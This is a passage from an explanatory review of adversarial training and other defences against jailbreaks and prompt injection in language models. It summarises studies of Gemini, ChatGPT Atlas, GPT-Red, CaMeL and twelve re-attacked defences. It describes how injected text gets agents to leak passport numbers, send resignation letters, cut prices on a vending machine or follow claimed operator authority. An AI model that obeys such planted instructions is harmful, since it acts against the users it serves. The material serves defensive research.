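| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
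|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

MixAT looks much weaker against unseen attacks in this study than in its designers' own tests. In those tests, with GCG added to its training, it let through 15% of requests on this model. In this study, one further attack raised the figure to 77%, while the others hardly ever worked.

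Nearly all of DAT's advantage comes from the inpainting attack, which is also how DAT generates its training prompts. The test used new requests, so the model had not simply memorised the prompts, but among the four kinds of unseen attack this counts as a known algorithm with new inputs. On GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, which were new to both methods, DAT did about as well as plain CAT. The main results include no past-tense or translated requests, although these are the paper's leading examples of the problem. There is therefore better evidence that earlier training covers too little natural language than that DAT has fixed this.

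Some of the other experiments do support the explanation. Raising the number of generated prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16 cut inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. Prompt quality also mattered, since sixteen prompts that had worked badly on the original model gave less protection than a single effective one.

The false positive figures in the two tables are not comparable. The original Llama-3-8B answered 98% of the harmless requests in one study and 66% in the other, so the researchers must have tested or scored it differently. The high figure for Circuit Breakers is also unreliable because their training data included XSTest.

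### Similar attacks and old skills

A defence can resist many unseen attacks if they all resemble the ones it trained on. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) keep a model's weights fixed and learn to strengthen or weaken some of its attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. They trained on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes, then tested on these and six other attacks. Across five models, training on 30 examples reduced the average attack success rate from 29% to 3%, while refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from about 9% to 10%.

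This trade-off seems much better than MixAT's. But five of the six new attacks use gradients to optimise tokens, as GCG does, and only PAIR works in a clearly different way. When Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models, the attacks succeeded 15% of the time on average, compared with 41% without the defence. They had trained the models in this test only on plain harmful requests and ordinary ones, which may explain part of the difference between 3% and 15%.

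In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that most new jailbreaks recombine skills from older ones, such as adopting a role or splitting a request into innocent parts. They used language models to extract the skills from 32 attack papers published over two years, then condensed them into a shorter list. A few skills from earlier papers could explain most of what later attacks did, and the explanations improved as the list covered more skills. They therefore train the model on many combinations of skills instead of finished attacks. They report that this substantially improved resistance to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several messages, and that the model refused few harmless requests.

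If they are right, developers can prepare for attacks that don't exist yet, because there are far fewer skills than jailbreaks. The Go experiments are a reason for caution, since KataGo kept losing to new variations of the ring attack. A model may not recognise a new attack even if people can describe it in familiar terms. The attacks in published papers may also involve a narrower range of skills than attackers use.

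*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that the failures provoked in training are too alike, because methods such as CAT usually push the model towards fixed harmful answers. It proposes attacking the model's activations to produce varied behaviour, without a fixed target answer. Hu and colleagues and Dabas and colleagues also find the training too narrow, but the three papers differ on what it lacks most.

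### Larger models and more computing power

Leading models are much larger than the ones in these experiments, so it matters whether size helps. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested models of widely different sizes from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as recognising spam, because even tiny models can do these well. The researchers attacked the models with GCG and two other kinds of suffix.

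Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, one model was easier to fool than another about 50 times smaller. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found that size did not predict resistance to jailbreaks among seven open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and that the models' ranking depended on how the testers measured success.

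Larger models learned more from each adversarial example, and their protection often carried over better to a new threat model. But each example takes more computation on a larger model, and for the same total computation, adversarial training made the smaller models more robust than the larger ones.

Howe and colleagues then measured how much more computation an attacker needs to keep the same success rate after further adversarial training. For every model size they studied, when the defender's computation doubled, the attacker's had to grow by less than that, so defence did not keep pace with attack. For example, if the attacker's computation grew with the square root of the defender's, four times as much training would only double the computation an attack needs.

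Attackers therefore gain when both sides increase their computing power at the same rate. Their advantage was smaller against larger models, and the researchers suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage if models become large enough. This is a long extrapolation from models that had at most 14 billion weights and mostly classified text. It also leaves out attackers who find a better method instead of running GCG for longer.

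### People who adapt over several messages

The strongest evidence that this training generalises is MixAT's result on Qwen2.5-32B. Although the model had trained on only one kind of real jailbreak, four other kinds almost never worked on it, and GCG succeeded 7.5% of the time. The human-written jailbreaks never succeeded, but they were static, so their writers could not adapt them after a refusal.

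*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested defended models, including ones trained with LAT and Circuit Breakers, against human red teamers who held conversations with them. The red teamers could begin with an innocent question, ask for a little more each time, and change their approach when the model refused. They succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests against defences whose reported attack success rates were below 10% for automated, single-message attacks.

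Such a conversation differs in form from the training data, since no single message need look harmful, and the attacker also adapts to the defence. It is hard to tell which matters more. Dabas and colleagues' results suggest that training on conversations can help with the difference in form. An attacker who adapts is harder to prepare for, and even Circuit Breakers, which don't depend on recognising particular prompts, later failed against attacks designed for them. Some developers have therefore put separate safety classifiers around the model, so an attacker who gets it to produce a harmful answer still has to get that answer past another system.

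## Gemini 2.5 trained against hidden instructions in emails and calendars

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little against prompt injection, because the injected instruction often asks for something harmless in itself, such as forwarding an email. The instruction is an attack only because it comes from someone other than the user, so the model has to identify who wrote each instruction.

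*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tried to train its language model Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions hidden in data. Earlier methods, including StruQ and SecAlign, had also trained models to do this. The Gemini team had been running automated attacks on successive versions of the model since early 2024, and for Gemini 2.5 they used the same attack programs to produce training data and to test the result. The paper's figures are for Flash, the smaller and faster version of each model, without the extra safeguards Google adds to its public products.

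### What the attacker tries to steal

In the main test, the conversation already contains the user's passport number. The user then asks Gemini to summarise their latest email or a calendar entry, and Gemini uses a tool to fetch it, including text that an attacker has planted there. The attack succeeds if Gemini then calls a second tool that emails the passport number to the attacker, or writes it into a calendar event that the attacker shares with the user. A program checks the tool call, so the attack fails if Gemini only describes the call or sends the word "placeholder" instead of the number.

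The attacker knows neither the passport number nor the rest of the conversation, so the same text has to work on many users. Formally, the attacker looks for the text x that maximises

> average over (d, u) of S(Gemini's response to u, d and x)

where d is the private information, u is the user's side of the conversation, and S is 1 if the response leaks d correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Attackers can't average over real users, so they invent conversations and hope that the results carry over. The researchers did the same, writing 2,000 conversations for each scenario and holding some back for testing. They report the success rate of the best text that each attack method found. A rate of 60% therefore means that one fixed text stole the number in 60% of the held-back conversations.

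### The automated attackers

The researchers used three search methods. In TAP, a language model writes many versions of the attack text, and the program drops the weak ones and develops the rest. TAP uses only Gemini's responses. Since an attack either works or fails, the researchers scored near misses by counting how many characters would have to change to turn the response into the desired tool call. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes a text and another suggests improvements, based on how likely Gemini was to leak the number. Beam Search starts with a blunt demand for the information and adds random tokens, keeping those that make a leak more likely. The last two methods need Gemini's internal probabilities, which outsiders can sometimes estimate.

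The researchers attacked Gemini 2.0, which had no defence against injection, in twelve scenarios that combined three kinds of private data, two tools and two text formats. In every scenario, at least one method produced a text that worked on more than 70% of the test conversations. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10. Password reset tokens were the hardest to steal, probably because Gemini had to copy about 65 characters without a mistake.

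Before trying training, the researchers tested eight defences that don't change the model's weights. Four alter the prompt and four try to detect attacks. One detector flags text that looks statistically improbable. Even when the researchers let it flag 1% of harmless text, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, because the TAP and Actor-Critic attacks produce ordinary sentences.

They ran each of the three attacks on each defence, using both texts prepared against the undefended model and texts optimised with the defence in place. The optimised texts did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations. In the other eight, the prepared texts did better. The researchers suspect that the defence gave the search a poor signal without removing the weakness, much as masked gradients do in image classifiers. A developer therefore needs to run the attacks with both kinds of text to get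 a realistic estimate.

One of the most effective defences was to place a warning after the fetched text, telling Gemini not to reveal private information. This kept TAP's success rate on the calendar tool to 10.8%, even when TAP could adapt to the warning.

### Turning successful attacks into training data

The researchers built the training set in three steps.

1. They generated a wide variety of conversations, with different tools, topics and kinds of private information.
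2. They ran the three attacks and gave the successful texts as examples to another model, which wrote thousands more in different styles and for different situations. They kept the texts that made Gemini obey the attacker.
3. For each successful attack, they produced a good response by adding the written warning and keeping Gemini's answer if the attack then failed. A separate model compared the answer with the user's request, without seeing the untrusted text, and the researchers discarded answers that seemed to follow somebody else's instructions.

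A good response carries out the user's request, such as summarising the email, and ignores the hidden instruction. The researchers trained Gemini on these examples. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and doesn't need a written answer for the model to copy.

The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Training and testing also used different conversations and private data. The calendar test therefore measures whether the training carries over to a new tool, but it uses the same attack algorithms that supplied the training data.

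### The results under old and new attacks

The table compares the success rates of the three attacks against Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. The researchers ran the attacks afresh against Gemini 2.5, and the private information was a passport number in every case.

| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
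| Email (in training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (held out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (held out) | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (held out) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

After the training, TAP was still almost certain to succeed against the calendar tool, and an attacker needs only one method that works. The averages don't show this weakness, because attack success fell by about 47 percentage points for each tool. The calendar's average fell that far only because Beam Search's success rate there collapsed. TAP also needed fewer queries to find its best texts, 2,160 for each tool compared with 2,700 and 4,320 against Gemini 2.0.

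Beam Search may have scored zero because Gemini 2.5 had learned to ignore strings of random tokens, or because the search had no useful signal to follow, as the researchers suspected with some of the earlier defences. Readable attacks still worked on the same tool, so Gemini had not learned to ignore hidden instructions in calendar entries in general.

Before these tests, the researchers had tried 1,799 prepared attack prompts on Gemini 2.5. The prompts involved five tools that were not in the training data and used texts optimised against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped there. The texts exploited weaknesses of the older model, and an attacker targeting users of the new one will optimise new texts against it.

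The gap between 18% and 94.6% probably exaggerates the effect of adapting, since the lower figure is an average over many texts and tools while the higher is for the best text on one tool. The comparison between the two Geminis also mixes the effect of adversarial training with the effects of every other difference between the models. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability partly explains why the readable attacks remained so effective. They had seen before that a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's.

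Adding the written warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning accounted for most of this drop, because it had already held TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training. This is a little discouraging, since Gemini 2.5 was trained on answers that Gemini had given with the warning in place, yet on the calendar it evidently did not behave as though the warning were still there. The warning also has drawbacks, since users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, for instance with a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also suspect that it works better in their simple test, where the attacker needs just one extra tool call, than it would against longer attacks.

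### Whether the training made Gemini less useful

Adversarial training lowered the ordinary accuracy of nearly all the image classifiers described earlier and led several open language models to refuse harmless requests. Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss in Gemini 2.5. Their main evidence is the model's score of 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences between answers. That score put it level with other top models at its launch.

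A small loss wouldn't show up in a leaderboard score, and the researchers give no score for the same model without the adversarial training. The result is still plausible, because Gemini learned to finish the user's task, whereas a model trained against jailbreaks learns to refuse and may refuse too much. The researchers also chose training answers close to what Gemini would have written itself, to change its other behaviour as little as possible.

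### Protection that nobody can measure

Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects against known attacks and may give some protection against others, though how much is "unquantifiable" because those attacks are unknown. They point out that they used the same three algorithms in training and testing. Of the four kinds of unseen attack, they tested new inputs, including a new tool, and known algorithms optimised against the trained model, but not an algorithm left out of training. Their attacks used only text and aimed to trigger a single additional tool call.

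Developers can partly measure how well a model resists new attacks by leaving some attack algorithms out of training and testing the model against them, as the studies of open models did. Nobody knows how closely those few attacks resemble the next one. For Gemini, this question is less pressing because even the known algorithms often succeeded. The researchers call adversarial training necessary but insufficient, and want further defences around the model.

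### Attackers that learn as the model improves

Google's attackers followed fixed search procedures, whereas OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that improves with practice. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user, so an attack could come from almost any website, document or email.

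OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to attack this agent. The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do. In one attack, an email in the user's inbox told the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf instead.

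OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that succeeded, and repeats the process. By December 2025, the company had given all Atlas users a version trained this way. But it published no success rates from before or after the training, and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

This is the same cycle of attack and retraining that failed to make KataGo safe after nine rounds. One problem in Go was that every attacker in the series used a variation of one trick. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a later attacker that trained against many different defending models at once, while they trained against it. The attacker was rewarded for successful injections, and the defenders for resisting them and completing their tasks. OpenAI then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to produce training data for its GPT-5.6 models.

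GPT-Red is a strong attacker. In a copy of a public competition whose scenarios it had not trained on, it beat the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. It also attacked an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

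The trained models resisted GPT-Red's attacks much better. An early version of GPT-Red found an attack that imitates the model's reasoning. It succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with only 0.05% of its direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI reports that general abilities were unaffected and that it checked specifically for needless refusals.

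The 0.05% figure comes from new scenarios, but the training data came from GPT-Red's own attacks. OpenAI gives no result for a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6, the kind of test that revealed weaknesses in the defended Go programs.

### Success rates in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes further use of the GPT-Red approach. In OpenAI's automated tests, the share of indirect injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI has dropped some of its older injection tests because recent models almost always pass them.

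Several developers use a test from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public red-teaming competitions. The test measures how often at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds in a scenario. OpenAI's figures in the table cover 1,810 attacks selected from competitions in early 2026. The Claude figures are Anthropic's, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The two companies may not have used exactly the same attacks.

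| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. Progress since late 2025 seems to have been fast. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred.

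Safeguards outside the model can matter as much as its training. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports results from Anthropic's May 2026 system card for a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on, 31.5% of hijacking attempts succeeded without the safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

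These impressive figures come from a benchmark of selected attacks, which is a static test like the one that gave 18% for Gemini 2.5. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the large competition described earlier, in which people attacked 13 models live. Participants had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user in its final answer. When the researchers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks, only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But people attacking that model live had succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

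The result also depends on which model the attacks had already beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made up mostly of attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

In the live competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest of the 13 models. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, even though Shi and colleagues had used their adversarial training to develop the Gemini 2.5 generation. The later Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to 16% of the replayed attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants were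 still finding successful attacks at about the same rate when the competition ended.

Real attackers would usually know less than these participants, who could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. But real attackers might be more skilled or persistent, as GPT-Red's lead over human red teamers suggests. Dziemian and colleagues argue that training the model is not enough, and that developers should also separate untrusted material from decisions about what an agent does.

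### Limiting what an agent can do

OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, give it specific tasks, and check the details when it asks them to confirm a purchase or an email. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds stricter limits into the agent's design and assumes that attackers may be able to deceive the language model.

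CaMeL uses two models. A planning model sees the user's request but no emails, web pages or other untrusted material, and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model extracts information from the untrusted material, but can't call tools or change the program. Ordinary software then runs the program step by step.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send some meeting notes to the address in Bob's latest email. The program fetches the email, uses the quarantined model to extract the address, fetches the notes and sends them. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the program won't do so, because it has no such step and no wording of the instruction can add one. Like the proofs for image classifiers, this guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they fall within its scope.

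The hidden text could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels before each tool call. For example, a rule could stop the agent from sending the notes to anyone who does not already have permission to read them. This protection depends on someone having written a suitable rule.

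The fixed program also makes the agent less flexible. If a user asks it to do whatever an email requests, the planning model can't list the steps without reading the email. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, studied a harder case, agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planning model has to write a program for a screen it never sees, with branches for whatever might appear. The programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for the office-style tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, though it improved some small open models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) argues that the loss of usefulness will probably shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

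Foerster and colleagues also found a way to attack their own system without adding any steps. Programs for web tasks usually include a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model detects a cookie notice, the program follows the branch for closing it, and the click takes the agent to the attacker's website. CaMeL's rules are little help because the position of a click on the screen doesn't show what the click will do. The researchers tried checking the quarantined model's answers against the page's code and against a second model, but an attacker can get past these checks too.

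Shi and colleagues recommend combining designs like CaMeL with adversarial training. Training could make the quarantined model harder to deceive, and the fixed program would limit the damage when an attacker deceived it anyway.

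## Twelve published language-model defences tested again by adaptive attackers

Google's researchers attacked Gemini with methods that adapted to its training, and found weaknesses that prepared attacks had missed. Most people who publish a defence for a language model instead test it with a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general attack program that uses little computation and isn't adjusted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences again with far more effort. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

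The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One of its lead authors, Chawin Sitawarin, had earlier helped design StruQ, one of the 12 defences.

### The defences and the attackers

The defences work in four ways:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
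- Three change the model's weights. Circuit Breakers disrupt the activations behind harmful answers, while StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model to ignore instructions hidden in data.
- Four add a detector that looks for suspicious text. These are Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Two rely on a secret. Data Sentinel checks whether the untrusted text distracts a second model from repeating a hidden key. MELON runs the agent again with a different request and suspects an injection if the agent calls the same tools.

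All the attackers repeatedly proposed an attack, saw how well it did and used the result to write a better one. The gradient attack was GCG, which the researchers used only on RPO. The reinforcement learning attack trained a language model to write attacks, giving it five tries in each of 32 sessions per example. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target. The human attackers were more than 500 people who competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

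The threat models ranged from full access to the model's weights to access to its answers only. The reinforcement learning attacker also received each paper's explanation of how its defence works. The researchers set no tight limit on computation because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence at all.

### Teaching a model to separate instructions from data

*StruQ* (2024) proposes separating instructions from data in the model's input. An ordinary program puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data into separately marked parts. The developer trains the model on inputs in this format, some with an extra instruction planted in the data, so that it learns to follow only the trusted instruction. The paper reports that the trained models withstood many kinds of hand-written injection and resisted optimised attacks better than before.

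Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied the same idea to larger models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. To make a training example, they take an ordinary request, such as one for an omelette recipe, and insert an unrelated question into its data, such as one about the origins of yoga. The original model answers each of the two separately. The recipe becomes the good answer and the history of yoga the bad one. Training then minimises this loss:

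> −log σ( β × [ log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer given the input with the planted question, and p₀ is the original model's probability for the same answer and input. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed scale. The loss falls as the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one increases compared with the original model.

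An earlier version, SecAlign, always put the planted question at the end, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, that was often the user's own request. With the planted question always at the end, the trained model completed 15.5% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84.5% when Chen and colleagues put about half of the planted questions at the beginning.

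Nine in ten training injections only add a request to the data, and the rest also imitate a new turn in the conversation. Even so, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 14.7% against the original.

### What happened to the trained defences

Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 96% of 80 AgentDojo cases. Their reinforcement learning attacker made StruQ models print a chosen word instead of doing their task in every case tested. It also had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on the harmful requests in HarmBench. Most of its attacks on the trained defences imitated instructions from the system's operator. The models had apparently learned to ignore stray requests in the data but still followed requests that claimed authority.

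The other groups did little better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search attack succeeded at least 95% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 90% to 94% of the time against three of the detectors. It succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, but agents using PIGuard or Protect AI completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a detector. MELON failed 89% of the time, and RPO failed 98% of the time against the reinforcement learning attacker. That attacker also got past Data Sentinel every time and made the model do a different task about as accurately as it would have with no defence.

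### People compared with programs

The competition had 40 challenges, covering ten models and five defences. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers didn't tell them whether a defence was present. Each challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

People and the search program both attacked 29 of the scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and people collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours people, because many of them worked independently on each scenario while the program had a single run. Only three participants tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The group's advantage therefore probably came largely from its size and variety. That advantage may not have lasted, since OpenAI's GPT-Red did far better than human red teamers in 2026.

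### What defenders can reply

The study judged defences by whether they broke, regardless of how much the attack cost. Meta-SecAlign did slow attackers somewhat in its data, where the median successful search needed 37 queries, compared with 14 for the original Llama model. In a later experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, Meta-SecAlign training raised the average cost of a successful attack from $0.88 to $5.92 but lowered the success rate only from 81.3% to 78.8%. Nasr and colleagues write that the defence gives "essentially no protection" against adaptive attackers. That slightly overstates the result, although a cost of about $6 is too low to deter many attackers.

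Defenders can also object that the attackers knew too much. The search program used the agent's responses to tune its text to one user task at a time. In Google's tests on Gemini, by contrast, a single text had to work on many users whose conversations the attacker couldn't see. An attacker without feedback from the real system would probably succeed less than 96% of the time.

The study's percentages also don't show which defence is best, because the researchers chose for each defence the attack they thought most likely to work, and mostly kept the benchmark that its designers had used. Choosing the attack to suit the defence is fair, because real attackers do the same. The rise from about 2% to 96% for Meta-SecAlign mixes two sets of tasks, but the difference in tasks explains little of the gap, since the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on the study's own 80 cases.

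Against human attackers, a defence could fail and still have some effect. On one task, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its reasoning switched on, from 11.1% to 0.4%. On another, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8% after PromptGuard was added to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each defence was tested on only one task, so these figures are rough. The researchers accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers.

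None of these replies justifies the original claims. A reported attack success rate near zero suggests that attacks will rarely work, and one method that usually works is enough to refute that. Chen and colleagues, who designed Meta-SecAlign, acknowledge in a revised version of their paper that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, and report that GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time against their Llama model with 70 billion weights.

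The result doesn't cover designs such as CaMeL, which Nasr and colleagues left out because, in most of their scenarios, hidden text can't alter a plan that the agent made before reading it.

### Fixed attacks and attacks optimised during training

Nasr and colleagues explain why the trained defences failed by comparing them with early adversarially trained image classifiers. Training on weak or precomputed attacks does not prepare a model for an attacker who adapts. They argue that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the developer optimises new attacks against the current model throughout training, as Mądry and colleagues did with PGD. Even then, the model is robust only to the kinds of attack that the training searched for.

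The reasoning is sound for images, where old adversarial examples soon stop fooling the updated model. But the study didn't train any models, so it doesn't directly compare the two methods for text. Circuit Breakers are also a poor example of training on fixed attacks, because they don't need attacks in training.

Data Sentinel's designers trained its detector with a min-max objective, against attacks meant to defeat it, but the new attacker still got through every time. The attack redefined the task instead of openly replacing it, which the training had probably not covered. KataGo also lost to new attackers after nine rounds of training against fresh ones. Optimising attacks during training may therefore be necessary, but it is not sufficient, and it is especially hard to know what the training has covered when the attacks are text.

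### A direct test in 2026

A year after the study, *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training directly. The team included Sitawarin and Meta-SecAlign's lead author. For each training example, they used PAIR to make 240 attempts at an injection that worked on the current model. Training a Llama model with 8 billion weights this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. They then reused the saved attacks, unchanged, to train Qwen3.6-27B.

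They also changed the loss. In Meta-SecAlign's version, p₀ describes how the original model behaves on the attacked input, where it usually follows the injected instruction. Suppose the original model gives the bad answer 1,000 times the probability of the good one. A trained model that gives the two equal probability then counts as much improved, though it is still unsafe. The SecPO loss takes p₀ from the same input without the injection, where the original model gives the good answer a much higher probability, so the same trained model would still have a high loss.

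The table shows how often three attacks, none of them used in training, succeeded on 1,024 text tasks. The search attack follows the design of Nasr and colleagues. The last column gives results for an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against each model.

| Model | Attacks in training | Loss | Search | TAP | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Simple, fixed (Meta-SecAlign) | Old | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
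| Llama 8B | Optimised during training | Old | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama 8B | Optimised during training | SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 27B | Simple, fixed (Meta-SecAlign) | Old | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen 27B | Optimised on Llama, then fixed | Old | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 27B | Optimised on Llama, then fixed | SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

Optimising attacks during training cut the success rates on Llama by more than 60% before any change to the loss, which supports the argument for this approach. The Qwen results complicate that argument, because Qwen trained only on a fixed set of attacks optimised against a different model, and with the new loss it ended up about as robust as Llama. A fixed set can evidently work if its attacks are strong and the loss is suitable. With the old loss, however, the search attack still succeeded on Qwen 60.9% of the time.

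The protection also carried over to agents. A reproduction of the study's search attack succeeded in 8.8% of 80 AgentDojo cases against the SecPO version of Qwen and 78.8% against the Meta-SecAlign version. The average successful attack cost $34.90. Injections written into pictures, a new type of change, never succeeded in 1,600 attempts per case. The model's scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

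These are the best results so far for an openly published defence of this kind, but they come from its designers. PAIR, TAP and the search attack are also similar, since in each a language model rewrites the text in response to feedback. Nobody has yet published an attack designed around SecPO's particular weaknesses, or results from a human competition against it. The attacks that still worked mostly presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task.

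### Surviving one strong attacker

Another defence shows why a single adaptive test is not enough. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model by having it answer attacked inputs while the original model, which saw only the clean input, scored every token of the answer. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. Two months later, Chen and colleagues ran the search attack on SecOPD, and it succeeded 86.7% of the time. Retraining on their saved attacks reduced this to 34.4%. Peng and colleagues had warned that future attacks might break their model and did not claim to have solved prompt injection.

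Commercial models now differ widely in how well they resist the search attack. Chen and colleagues collected figures showing that it succeeded in every case against Gemini 3 Pro and in 86% of cases against GPT-5.2. In their own runs, it succeeded in 90% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 11.3% against GPT-5.5. Attackers are also improving. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can devise new attack algorithms that defeat models trained to resist attacks, including Meta-SecAlign.

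## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and their public trials

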